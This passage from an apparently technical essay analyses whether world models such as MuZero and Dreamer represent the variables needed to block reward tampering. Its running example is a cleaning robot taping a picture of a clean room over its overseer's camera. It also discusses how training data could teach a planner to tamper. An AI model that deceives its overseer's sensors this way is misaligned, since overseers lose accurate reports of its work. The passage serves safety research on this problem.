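The first term compares the predicted reward with the observed reward $u$. The second compares the predicted value with a return $G$. In board games $G$ is the final result, and in Atari it is the next few rewards plus the search's estimate of the rewards after them. The third compares the policy with $\pi$, the share of search visits each action received. The last term discourages large network weights.

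No term in MuZero's training loss compares a latent state with an observation. Schrittwieser and colleagues wrote that the latent state need not contain enough information to reconstruct the observation and need not match the true state of the environment. MuZero still matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi and set a record on Atari games at the time, so strong planning evidently does not require such a match.

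MuZero's dynamics function predicts only a reward and another unlabelled vector, so a reward program that reads camera pictures can't be run on its predictions. This rules out current-reward-function optimisation with such a program, and the designer would have to rely on the reward head.

### Value equivalence and the merged state

Grimm and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a theoretical account of models like MuZero's. It relies on the Bellman update, the basic calculation of reinforcement learning. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that gives each state a number, the update is

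$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s')\,],\qquad a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, usually just below 1. To apply the definition, one first chooses some policies, $\Pi$, and some functions of this kind, $\mathcal{V}$. A model is value equivalent to the environment for that choice if its update matches the environment's for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and every $v$ in $\mathcal{V}$. Adding policies or functions to the sets rules out more models.

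*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) develops a version without the set of functions, in which the model must give every policy in $\Pi$ its correct long-run value. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) explains that a model that does this for all deterministic policies is good enough for optimal planning, and that a simplified form of MuZero's loss puts an upper bound on how far a model falls short of this standard. The aim of the standard is to keep a network of limited size from using capacity on aspects of the environment that make no difference to returns. These can include the condition of a lens, which the designer may want the model to represent.

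After its first action, the robot has either cleaned the room and left the lens open, or taped a picture of a clean room over the lens and left the floor dirty. Suppose the overseer will assess the room twice and give a reward of 1 each time in both cases, whatever the robot does in the meantime. A value-equivalent model can then represent both cases with a single latent state $m$. With no discounting, the correct value is 2 in both, and the best next action is to wait, because any other action carries a penalty. All three of MuZero's losses are as low with the merged state as with two separate states.

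The clean room and the taped lens share the latent state $m$, so a probe that reads $m$ gives the same answer for both, and any change to $m$ affects both. Suppose the designer replaces the reward predicted for $m$ with $\rho$ and scores the robot's options for a single assessment, using the costs from the original example. Cleaning scores $0.9\rho-0.3$, taping scores $\rho-0.1$ and waiting scores 0. Cleaning beats taping only if $\rho$ is below −2, but waiting then beats both, so no choice of $\rho$ makes the robot clean. The designer could forbid taping in this example, where the action has a label. In a real robot, taping is a long series of motor commands that someone would first have to recognise.

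Now suppose the picture falls off with probability 0.2 before the second assessment, while the robot waits. The expected second reward is still 1 for the clean room but 0.8 for the taped lens. One latent state cannot predict both numbers, so an accurate model needs a different latent state for each case.

The pressure to do so may be weak. If a fraction $q$ of these episodes in the training data involve tape, the best single prediction for the merged state is $1-0.2q$, and merging adds

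$$0.04\,q\,(1-q)$$

to the mean squared error. That comes to 0.01 if half the episodes involve tape, but only about 0.0004 if one in a hundred does. A robot that has mostly behaved well therefore has a world model with little reason to represent the tape.

Even an accurate model doesn't have to represent the tape as tape. It only has to record that the expected second reward is 0.8. Suppose the room is clean and the lens is open, but a muddy dog outside will come in and dirty the floor with probability 0.2. If the robot only ever waits, this case has the same predicted rewards as the taped lens, so the two can share a latent state. If the robot can also shut the door, which affects only the case with the dog, a model that is accurate for policies that shut the door has to distinguish the two. Which states can be merged therefore depends on the set $\Pi$ in the definition. The first version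 of the example allowed merging only because it assumed that nothing the robot did would change the reward. If the robot could peel the picture off, the reward would drop to 0 in the taped case and stay at 1 in the clean room, and a model accurate for that action would need two states.

A further complication is that the original MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic. After the robot waits with the lens covered, the function returns a single next state with an expected reward of 0.8, rather than one state in which the picture has fallen and another in which it has stayed. The fallen picture may therefore have no latent state of its own anywhere in the search tree. Later versions of MuZero can handle random transitions.

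### What small MuZero agents retained

MuZero's loss allows merging but does not require it. The representation function receives the full observation, and apart from the mild penalty on large weights, nothing in the loss favours discarding unneeded information.

de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, looked at what a trained agent had kept. They used MountainCar, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Its true state consists of the car's position and velocity, and MuZero had a latent state of four numbers. The researchers encoded the whole range of positions and velocities and projected the results into three dimensions. The true state space was still largely recognisable, although the encoding had curved it, stretched some parts and compressed others. The values had also distorted it. Situations that were neighbours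 in position and velocity, but had very different prospects, ended up far apart.

This shows that training on rewards alone can preserve much of the environment's state. But position and velocity both matter for reaching the top of the hill, so we would expect a value-equivalent model to keep them. The experiment did not include a variable that the agent could see but that was irrelevant to its return, which would have been a closer match to permanent tape on a lens.

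The researchers also computed the latent states of a successful run in two ways. In one, they encoded every observation with the representation function. In the other, they encoded only the first observation and let the dynamics function produce the rest. Across repeated experiments, the two sequences occupied different regions of the latent space, even though they described the same run. The loss compares only the outputs of the heads, so the two functions can use different codes for the same situation. A designer who wants to edit the latent state might therefore learn to recognise a covered lens in encoded observations but fail to recognise it in the imagined states that the planner scores.

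de Vries and colleagues tried two extra losses to bring the codes together. A contrastive loss pulled each imagined state towards the encoding of the observation that actually followed. A decoding loss trained an additional network to recover the observation from the imagined state. Both made learning faster on MountainCar, and the contrastive loss was especially good at keeping the two sequences close. Neither helped reliably on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart.

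Their implementation, like the original, also rescales each latent vector so that its smallest number is 0 and its largest is 1. This makes the numbers depend on one another, so overwriting one can produce a vector that the network could never have produced itself. The network's predictions for such a vector may mean little.

### When predicting costs is enough to recover the state

For one class of problems there is a proof of when reward prediction recovers the full state. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, studied systems in which the state changes linearly, the noise is Gaussian, the agent sees a noisy linear function of the state, and the cost (the negative of a reward) is quadratic:

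$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t,\qquad c_t=x_t^\top Q\,x_t+u_t^\top R\,u_t .$$

Their method learns a latent state from recent observations and actions by predicting cumulative costs, without reconstructing observations. It then learns the latent dynamics either by predicting the next latent state directly or, as MuZero does, by predicting later costs. Both approaches provably produce a controller whose excess cost shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, up to logarithmic factors, where $T$ is the length of the single training run.

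The proof assumes that every part of the state eventually shows up in the costs. For a state with $d$ dimensions, the matrix

$$\bar{Q}=\sum_{t=0}^{d-1}(A^t)^\top Q\,A^t$$

must have no direction in which it is zero. A two-dimensional example shows what this demands. Let $x_1$ be the dirt on the floor and $x_2$ the dust on a lens, and let only the dirt have a cost. Suppose the dirt at the next step is $a x_1+b x_2$, where $b$ is positive because, say, a separate cleaning machine steers by the same camera and misses spots when the lens is dusty. The dust at the next step is $c x_2$. Then

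$$\bar{Q}=\begin{pmatrix}1+a^2 & ab\\ ab & b^2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \det\bar{Q}=b^2 .$$

If $b$ is zero, the dust never affects the cost, so no amount of cost data will recover it. Otherwise, the assumption holds, and a model that predicts costs accurately has to include the dust. This is the linear counterpart of the example of the picture that might fall off.

The recovered state still has no labels. After a fixed rescaling, the cumulative cost is the squared length of the state vector. Rotating or reflecting a vector doesn't change its length, so the method can recover the state only up to a rotation or reflection. Instead of two numbers for dirt and dust, it may learn their sum and their difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$. These contain the same information and support equally good control, but overwriting the first number changes both the dirt and the dust.

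Tian and colleagues also found a theoretical counterpart to the mismatch in MountainCar. If the method learns the encoding and a one-step prediction separately, the two can end up rotated relative to each other. Tian and colleagues fit an additional matrix to align them. They say MuZero avoids this problem by predicting several steps ahead, but de Vries and colleagues saw the codes diverge in agents that also predicted several steps ahead.

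The guarantee also depends on how the data were collected. The training run uses random control inputs that push the system in every direction, whereas an agent that has learned its task well repeats a narrow range of actions.

### Accuracy falls away from the training policy

He and colleagues measured what this narrowness did to MuZero. They studied the original algorithm on small tasks, so their results are better evidence about that training method than about today's strongest agents. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of the spacecraft-landing task Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, and saved each network at several stages of training. All three tasks were deterministic and fully visible to the agent, the conditions MuZero was designed for.

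The basic measurement is a model's value prediction error, which is the absolute difference between the discounted sum of rewards that the environment delivers and the sum that the model predicts for the same sequence of actions from the same state. On the agent's own policy, each model's error was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily with the length of the prediction, even within the 10 steps (5 in Breakout) over which the models had been trained. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent, even for the policy that had gathered their data.

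They then took every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other two games, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. In all three games, the less likely a sequence was, the larger the error. This pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, perhaps because the agent's behaviour became more predictable.

Another test used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models were badly wrong about later, better policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for the policies to earn noticeably different rewards.

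These errors limited planning. The researchers removed the value head's estimates from the search to isolate the dynamics model's contribution, and gave all actions equal priority instead of following the learned policy. This unguided search worked when it used the true environment as its model, but with the learned model it did only moderately well in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Restoring the learned policy helped, partly because it kept the search near familiar actions, where the model was more accurate.

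Taping the lens is an unfamiliar action for a robot that has learned to clean, so a MuZero-like model is likely to be least accurate there and could overestimate or underestimate the reward. The learned policy may keep the search from considering the tape, but this protection is accidental. MuZero adds random noise to the policy at the root of the search to encourage exploration, so the robot might try the tape by chance, and one successful attempt would enter the training data. Severing the path deliberately requires accurately predicting what would follow the taping if the lens had stayed open, which is harder, and the training data contains no examples of that combination.

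He et al. cautioned against extending their conclusions to models trained with additional losses. They suggested that a model that also reconstructs observations might generalise better from limited data, because each observation provides a richer training signal than a reward. Dreamer is the best-known agent with such a model.

### Dreamer also has to reconstruct what it sees

DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) presented in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, remains a standard point of comparison. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still treats it as representative of agents with latent world models. Its latent state has two parts. The recurrent part, $h_t$, is a deterministic summary of the past. The stochastic part, $z_t$, is a set of discrete variables that the model samples at each step. Together they form a recurrent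 state-space model:

| Component | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Sequence model | $h_t=f(h_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1})$ |
| Encoder | $z_t\sim q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)$, using the current observation $x_t$ |
| Dynamics predictor | $\hat z_t\sim p(\hat z_t\mid h_t)$, without the observation |
| Heads | reward $\hat r_t$, continuation $\hat c_t$ and reconstructed observation $\hat x_t$, all from $(h_t,z_t)$ |

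The recurrent part lets the model keep track of things missing from the current observation, as Oh (2026) explains in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*. If the robot saw tape on the lens a minute ago and has since turned away, $h_t$ can still hold that information.

The prediction loss has one term for each head:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}=-\ln p(x_t\mid h_t,z_t)-\ln p(r_t\mid h_t,z_t)-\ln p(c_t\mid h_t,z_t).$$

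Dreamer's prediction losses penalise errors in reconstructing the observation and in predicting the reward and whether the episode continues. Two more losses compare the encoder's distribution over $z_t$, which uses the observation, with the dynamics predictor's distribution, which doesn't. One trains the predictor to match the encoder's distribution. The other, with a tenth of the weight, trains the encoder to make its distribution easier to predict. Unlike MuZero's training, this directly encourages the model to use the same code for observed and imagined states.

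Dreamer trains a policy on imagined trajectories instead of searching a tree. Starting from encoded real experience, it uses the dynamics predictor and its current policy to sample trajectories of 16 steps. The reward head predicts the reward at each step, and a value head, which Hafner and colleagues call the critic, estimates the return beyond the last one. The policy, or actor, learns to choose actions that lead to higher returns. In the real environment, the agent samples actions from this policy without looking ahead. The decoder helps shape the latent state during training but isn't used to generate the imagined trajectories, though people can use it to view them.

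Hafner and colleagues blocked one kind of training signal at a time from shaping Dreamer's latent representation, on 14 tasks. The agent's performance depended mostly on the reconstruction signal and much less on reward and value prediction. Most of what Dreamer's latent state contains therefore comes from learning to predict observations, whereas everything in MuZero's comes from rewards and decisions based on them.

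The model now needs different latent states for the clean room and the taped lens whenever the robot's sensors show the difference. If the robot can see the dirty floor, the decoder must be able to draw a dirty floor from the latent state, even if the reward stays at 1 forever. If the robot sees only the picture from the taped camera, the two cases look the same. Its memory $h_t$ could still separate them because it takes in past actions, but the loss encourages this only if the difference affects what the model has to predict later.

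| What the robot sees | Taped picture | Must MuZero separate the cases? | Must Dreamer separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The floor itself | Permanent | No | Yes |
| The floor itself | May fall off | Yes | Yes |
| Only the camera's picture | Permanent | No | No |
| Only the camera's picture | May fall off | Yes | Yes |

These answers assume a model that minimises its loss exactly. In practice, a strip of tape on a distant camera may take up only a few pixels, so leaving it out adds little to the reconstruction loss. The loss that makes the encoder more predictable also discourages it from keeping small details. Hafner and colleagues describe having to balance this loss so that the model would ignore clutter in complex three-dimensional scenes but keep fine details in games where single pixels can matter.

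Unlike the original MuZero, Dreamer samples $\hat z_t$, so some imagined trajectories can contain a fallen picture and others a picture that stays up, each with its own latent state. The probabilities may still be wrong. To keep the model from oversimplifying, Dreamer stops penalising the gap between encoder and predictor once it is below 1 nat, a unit of information. Suppose the predictor gives the fall a probability of 0.5 when the true probability is 0.2. The gap is about 0.69 nats whichever outcome occurs, so that loss would never correct the mistake in a room where nothing else is uncertain.

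A decoder also makes current-reward-function optimisation feasible again, because a designer can decode each imagined state into a picture and run the reward program on it. As before, this does not protect against tape.

### The overseer's belief leaves a trace only through its effects

The robot's sensors never show the overseer's belief directly, so reconstruction alone gives the model no reason to represent it. As with the hidden diamonds in the grid, the test is whether knowing it would improve some later prediction. Let $B$ be the belief. Suppose that for every course of action the robot might take,

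$$p(x_{>t},r_{>t},c_{>t}\mid \text{history},\text{actions},B)=p(x_{>t},r_{>t},c_{>t}\mid \text{history},\text{actions}).$$

Then knowing $B$ would not change the predicted observations, rewards or continuation. A latent state without any information about $B$ achieves the same loss as one that includes it, so Dreamer can leave $B$ out.

An overseer might watch a cleaning robot on a screen in another building while a program calculates the reward from the weight of dirt in the robot's bin. If the overseer writes in a report that the robot is careless, and the report has no consequences during training, the model can predict just as well without representing that opinion. If the overseer instead comes in with a mop whenever they think the floor is dirty, the robot will see them arrive, and a model that anticipates the visit will predict the robot's observations better. If the overseer switches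 the robot off, anticipating this helps the continuation head predict when the episode ends.

In the original example the belief determines the reward, so both Dreamer and MuZero need some information about it. If the belief affects only the next reward, the model can record only that the next reward will be 1. It need not represent a person who has been persuaded of something, and a change to this part of the latent state would be indistinguishable from a change to the predicted reward. A richer representation becomes useful when the same belief has several consequences, for example when an overseer who thinks the room is clean gives the reward, stops watching and sends the robot to the next room. Even then, the loss doesn't determine whether the model stores the belief once and derives the consequences from it, or stores each consequence separately.

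### How Dreamer 4 rearranged the parts

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which replaces the recurrent model with transformers and divides training into phases. Dreamer 4 learned from recorded play alone to obtain diamonds in Minecraft, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

In the first phase, the designers train a tokenizer to compress video frames by hiding a random share of each image and having it reconstruct the whole, without using any rewards. They then freeze the tokenizer and train a dynamics model to predict each new frame's compressed representation from earlier frames and actions. Much of the video can lack action labels. In the second phase, they add heads that predict actions and rewards for a given task, and train them together with the dynamics model. In the third phase, they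 freeze the transformer and improve the policy on imagined trajectories, updating only the policy and value heads. A penalty keeps the new policy close to the one learned from the recordings.

Because the tokenizer is trained before there is any reward, the reward cannot influence which details of a frame survive compression. Kim (2026) argues in the conceptual paper *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* that a state can be good enough to predict future observations and still lack distinctions that matter for reward. Suppose the overseer's mood affects the reward, but the recordings show only the room and never the overseer. The reward head can then only guess the mood from visible features that happened to accompany it.

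Dreamer 4 also has no single vector that carries the past forward. Its dynamics model uses the representations of earlier frames each time it predicts a new one. If the robot saw the tape ten frames ago, the information may still be in that frame's representation and in the transformer's internal activations. Overwriting the current frame's representation would leave those copies in place, and the model could use them to predict the tape again at the next step.

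The new design is easier to work with in one respect, because one arrow of the causal graph is known from the architecture. The task description and the reward head use special tokens that can read everything else in the model, while nothing else can read them. The predicted world therefore affects the predicted reward, with no path back. Hafner and colleagues set up the tokens this way so that the model's predictions about the world would depend on the agent's actions and not on its task. But the arrows among the lens, the picture and the overseer's belief all lie inside the part that the model learned.

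### Models without a decoder

Reconstruction uses model capacity on details that may never matter, so some designers have removed it. *MuDreamer* (2024) describes Dreamer's pixel loss as forcing all the information in an observation through the hidden state, and sets out to train a Dreamer-type model without it. The argument that a visible dirty floor must have its own latent state relies on the pixel loss, so it doesn't apply to such a model. Which details the latent state keeps then depends on the other predictions the designer trains the model to make.

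Kim arranges world models along a spectrum according to what they preserve. Models that reconstruct pixels are at one end. Models such as V-JEPA 2, which learns from video, are further along and predict a learned summary of the next observation instead of the observation itself. MuZero and its relatives EfficientZero and TD-MPC2 are further still, with models that keep what matters for value. Kim argues that no position is best in general, because a good latent state preserves what its purpose requires.

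None of these losses was designed for severing a path, which requires the latent state to distinguish a covered lens from a clean room even where the distinction improves neither the agent's score nor its predictions. A designer could add that requirement directly, for example with a small decoding loss for the lens alone, as de Vries and colleagues did for the full observation. That would need recordings labeled to show whether the lens was covered. It would guarantee only that the latent state contains the information, not that one number holds it, since a decoder can read the lens from a mixture of many numbers as easily as from one.

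## When training data can single out one latent variable

To overwrite the condition of the lens, a designer needs it to have its own coordinate or coordinates in the vector, which can change while the dirt on the floor stays the same. Training reliably produces such coordinates only if the lens's condition is identifiable, meaning that the data and the model's assumptions determine it up to harmless relabelling or rescaling.

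### Rotating the latent state

Let $m$ be the dirt on the floor and $d$ the dust on the lens, and suppose they are independent Gaussian variables, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A model trained on images that show both might learn these two numbers. It might equally well learn

$$z_1=m\cos\theta+d\sin\theta,\qquad z_2=-m\sin\theta+d\cos\theta$$

for any angle $\theta$. The new numbers are also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and the decoder can rotate them back before it draws the picture. Every angle therefore fits the images equally well, and more images of the same kind cannot favour the angle 0, at which $z_2$ is the dust. The linear model that Tian and colleagues learned from costs had the same freedom, which is why overwriting one of its numbers could change both the dirt and the dust.

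The error from such an edit depends on the angle. Suppose the lens is dusty ($d=2$) and the floor is average ($m=0$). At 45 degrees, $z_1$ and $z_2$ both equal $\sqrt2$. A designer who mistakes $z_2$ for the dust variable and sets it to 0 gets a state with $d=1$ and $m=1$, so half the dust remains and the floor is dirtier. Even at 10 degrees, the edit raises $m$ to about 0.34.

The same problem arises with any independent continuous variables $u_1$ and $u_2$. Let $F_1$ and $F_2$ be their distribution functions, and let $\Phi$ be the distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Then $\Phi^{-1}(F_i(u_i))$ is a standard Gaussian variable. If we convert both variables in this way, rotate them, and convert them back, the results are still independent and have exactly the same distribution as $u_1$ and $u_2$, but each is now a mixture of both. A flexible decoder can undo the whole operation.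 Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen published a general result of this kind for nonlinear models in 1999. Francesco Locatello and colleagues showed in 2019 that no method can separate latents using unlabelled data alone, without further assumptions about the model or the data.

Changes over time can support such an assumption. Suppose the dirt keeps 0.9 of its value from one step to the next, apart from random noise, the dust keeps 0.5, and neither affects the other. The covariance between $z_1$ at one step and $z_2$ at the step before is then

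$$-0.4\,\sin\theta\cos\theta .$$

A model that lets each latent depend only on its own past can fit this only if the covariance is zero, so the only angles left are 0 and the quarter turns, which swap the two numbers or change their signs. The method fails if dirt and dust persist at the same rate. It also relies on a false assumption if the dust affects the dirt, as it did when a cleaning machine used the dusty camera to steer.

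### Interventions that separate the factors

Interventions are more widely useful because they can separate variables that do affect one another. Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2022), in *CITRIS*, studied image sequences in which someone sometimes intervenes on the underlying causes. They assume $K$ causal factors, each of which may be a single number or a vector, and an image $X^t$ at every step:

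$$C_i^{t+1}=f_i\big(\mathrm{pa}(C_i^{t+1}),\epsilon_i\big),\qquad X^t=h(C_1^t,\dots,C_K^t,E^t).$$

The parents of a factor, $\mathrm{pa}(C_i^{t+1})$, all belong to the previous step, so no factor affects another within a step. The noises $\epsilon_i$ are independent, and the mechanisms stay the same over time. The function $h$ is invertible, so each image determines every factor and the observation noise $E^t$. A log records which factors someone intervened on at each step, but not the values they chose. The interventions can be soft, meaning they only change a factor's probabilities.

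Lippe and colleagues prove that if every intervention in the data acts on both of two factors or on neither, then for some causal graphs the images and the log are not enough to tell the two factors apart. In their example, a ball moves in two dimensions with Gaussian coordinates, and any pair of perpendicular axes describes its motion equally well.

Their positive result is that, in this setting and with suitably varied interventions, a model can recover the *minimal causal variables*. To define these, they divide each factor by an invertible map into a part that responds to the intervention and a part that does not:

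$$s_i(C_i)=\big(s_i^{\text{var}}(C_i),\,s_i^{\text{inv}}(C_i)\big).$$

$s_i^{\text{inv}}$ must be independent of whether anyone intervened, given the factor's parents. $s_i^{\text{inv}}$ and $s_i^{\text{var}}$ must also be independent of each other, given the parents and the intervention. Of all the divisions that meet both conditions, the chosen one puts as much information as possible into $s_i^{\text{inv}}$. The minimal causal variable is the remaining part, $s_i^{\text{var}}$. The model gives it its own group of coordinates and puts everything it cannot assign to a factor into a leftover group.

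If a technician tapes over the lens but never touches the dust on it, the identified variable is whether the lens is taped, and the dust can end up in the leftover group. A cut at the identified variable then won't stop a robot that learns to blow dust at the camera. The interventions in the data therefore need to cover the ways the robot might tamper, including ones nobody has seen it use.

The model learns the groups because the training allows each group's predicted distribution to depend on only one entry of the log:

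$$p(z^{t+1}\mid z^t,I^{t+1})=\prod_i p\big(z_{(i)}^{t+1}\mid z^t,I_i^{t+1}\big).$$

Here $z_{(i)}$ is the group for factor $i$, and $I_i$ is 1 when someone intervenes on that factor. In the Gaussian example, suppose an intervention raises the mean dust from 0 to 2. With the axes at 45 degrees, the means of $z_1$ and $z_2$ both rise by $\sqrt2$, but $z_1$ is assigned to the dirt, so its prediction can't use the dust entry of $I$. A model that still predicts the usual distribution for $z_1$ loses 1 nat of likelihood, on average, at each such step. At an angle $\theta$ the loss is $2\sin^2\theta$. If the interventions occur at one step in a thousand, the loss averaged over all steps is at most 0.002 nats, so training with so few interventions only weakly favors the right axes.

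A complete log may be hard to obtain. A later method, BISCUIT, tries to infer from the agent's actions which variables each action affects. Its main condition, according to the survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), is that each variable has a distinct pattern of interactions and that there are at least $\lfloor\log_2 n\rfloor+2$ actions for $n$ variables, or only 11 actions for 1,000 variables. Distinct patterns are harder to get than enough actions. For example, a robot that can influence the overseer only through the camera has no action that directly affects the overseer's belief. It would have one if it could also speak to the overseer.

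Discrete variables can also be hard to separate. *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (2022) describes a method that separated a robot arm from a circuit of lights and learned the causal graph connecting them. It worked reliably only when the lights' brightness was continuous. Discrete lights violated the assumptions of the method's identifiability theorem, and the model had difficulty separating them. Tape on a lens and an overseer's verdict of "clean" are also discrete. CITRIS allows discrete factors, so this is a limit of one method rather than of the whole approach.

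The lights experiment also shows two ways to change a latent variable after finding it. When the researchers changed the latent for the arm without computing any effects, only the arm moved in the reconstructed image. When they treated the change as an intervention, the arm could switch on lights, which could in turn affect other lights. A planner that cuts a path at the lens needs an intervention, because it has to compute the picture, the belief and the reward from the lens's new value.

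### Changing the overseer's information without changing the room

In ordinary operation, the state of the floor, the picture on the overseer's screen and the overseer's belief nearly always agree. Separating them requires episodes in which someone changes the overseer's information, or another part of the reward channel, independently of the task. The robot could produce some of these episodes by tampering, but the designer wants to prevent that, so people have to produce them.

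| What changes | Who can change it separately | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Condition of the lens | A technician who covers it at random times | Staff time, and the overseer can't watch the robot |
| Picture on the screen | An engineer who replays an old recording | The overseer receives false information |
| Overseer's belief | A colleague who phones with a report on the room | As above, and someone must ask what the overseer believes |
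| Reward program | An engineer who switches versions | Little, but some delivered rewards are wrong |

The timing of the changes should be random. If the technician covers the lens only when the floor is dirty, a model can again use one as a sign of the other. Each change also has to occur alone in some episodes. If a phone call accompanies every replayed recording, the data contain only joint interventions on the picture and the belief, and CITRIS proves that these two variables may then be inseparable.

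The overseer's belief is the hardest case. The robot's images never show it, so the assumption that $h$ is invertible fails, and the designer would have to add a record of the overseer's answers to the training data. The assumption that mechanisms stay the same may fail too, because an overseer who discovers a replayed recording will probably trust the screen less afterwards. If the model's time steps are long, the picture and the belief can both change within one step, which CITRIS also excludes. A simulator avoids the staffing costs, but its designers decide what the simulated overseer believes.

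The same episodes would also make tampering easier for an ordinary planner, one without a working cut. From them, the world model learns what reward follows when the lens is covered in a dirty room. A planner with a working cut needs this information to predict the channel correctly, but an ordinary planner can use it to choose to tape over the lens. The designer would therefore be wise to keep a model trained on these episodes away from ordinary planners.

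### What a competent agent must have learned

More capable agents might make this effort unnecessary, since an agent that copes with many different situations presumably has a good model of what causes what. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a version of this claim. The paper considers an agent that makes one decision after being told how the environment has been altered. The alterations include every local intervention, which changes a variable's value by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, and every random mixture of such interventions. If the agent chooses optimally after all of them, then for almost all decision tasks of this kind, its choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable upstream of its utility. If it falls short of the optimum by at most $\delta$, the errors in the recovered probabilities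 grow in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small, and weak causal links may be missing.

An agent's choices can reveal a probability. Suppose an agent earns 1 for correctly predicting whether the overseer will call the room clean. With a picture taped over the lens, the overseer calls it clean with probability 0.8, which the questioner does not know. The questioner offers the agent a mixture in which the lens is taped and, with probability $1-q$, someone also forces the verdict to be "dirty". The chance of "clean" is then $0.8q$, so the best prediction switches from "dirty" to "clean" as $q$ rises past 0.625. From this switching point, the questioner calculates the unknown probability as $0.5/0.625=0.8$. The proof repeats this kind of calculation along each causal path, working from the utility back through its causes.

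In this example the overseer's verdict is upstream of the utility, so the theorem covers it. But the theorem requires the agent to do well under interventions on the verdict, the lens and everything else that matters. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can generalise to these interventions only if its training data identify the causal model. The technician and the replayed recording are therefore needed again. Their theorem also excludes decisions that affect the utility by changing the environment, so it applies to a system that predicts what the overseer will say but not to a robot that cleans or tapes. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such agents.

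Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do consider agents that act on their environment. The agent receives goals made up of as many as $n$ steps and achieves each with at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability. It sees the full state of a finite environment in which every state can be reached from every other. From its choices alone, an algorithm can estimate the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

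$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

The algorithm offers the agent pairs of alternatives. For example, the agent can press button A and win if the taped picture falls on no more than $k$ of the agent's next visits, or press button B and win if the picture falls on more than $k$. The value of $k$ at which the agent switches buttons shows how likely the agent thinks the picture is to fall.

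For an optimal agent with goals of 101 steps, the bound is about 0.057 when the picture falls with probability 0.2. When it falls with probability 0.01, the bound is 0.014, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may have learned nothing about whether the picture can fall. The theorem thus gives the least assurance about rare events. It gives no assurance about agents that are only good at goals for the next step, and Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. If nobody can remove the tape, another assumption fails, because the robot can never return to a state with an open lens.

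Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the restrictions. The agent may now choose at random, provided $\delta$ is below one half, because an agent with $\delta$ of one half could toss a coin between the two buttons and reveal nothing. The agent also need not see the full state. Cifuentes also showed that, for deterministic agents in a fully visible environment, goals with just two alternatives are enough, which greatly reduces the number of goals the agent must be good at.

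The result for hidden states holds even if all states look identical to the agent, but only because the goals refer to the hidden states. Someone outside can see whether the picture fell and tell whether the agent has won, while the agent may succeed without knowing it. The agent wanders at random, which is optimal because the goals have no deadline, and its knowledge shows only in which button it presses first. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false, and that an optimal agent need not know the hidden world if the goals refer only to observations. A designer seems to need this kind of result for the overseer's belief, which the robot never sees. But the second caveat applies to a robot trained to obtain delivered reward, because its goal concerns a number it receives and not what the overseer believes.

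Most trained planners also pursue one reward rather than a large family of goals. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much an optimal policy reveals about its environment in that case. Under a uniform prior over environments with $n$ fully visible states and $m$ actions, learning which deterministic, memoryless policy is optimal provides exactly $n\log_2 m$ bits, for any reward that is not the same in every state. With 1,000 states and four actions, that is 2,000 bits about an environment described by nearly four million independent probabilities. Writing down one action for each state also takes exactly 2,000 bits, so an optimal cleaner reveals which action is best in each state and very little about what the other actions would have done.

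### Information without a location

These theorems show that a questioner could work out a model of the environment from the agent's choices, whatever happens inside the agent. They do not refer to a latent vector. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”*, a post about the 2024 theorem, argues that the term "world model" is misleading because the recovered graph need not correspond to anything the agent uses in its own reasoning. The questioner also chooses the variables, so asking a person about blood pressure and arterial stiffness would produce a different graph from asking the same person about diet and life expectancy. Similarly, the recovered graph will contain a variable called "the overseer's belief" if, and only if, the questioner includes it.

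One of the theorem's authors replied under the post and accepted another of its criticisms, that real agents are not told directly how their environment has changed. The author argued that adapting without being told is strictly harder, so an agent that manages it must have learned at least as much. This supports the claim about how much the agent has learned, but it still doesn't show where the agent stores what it learned.

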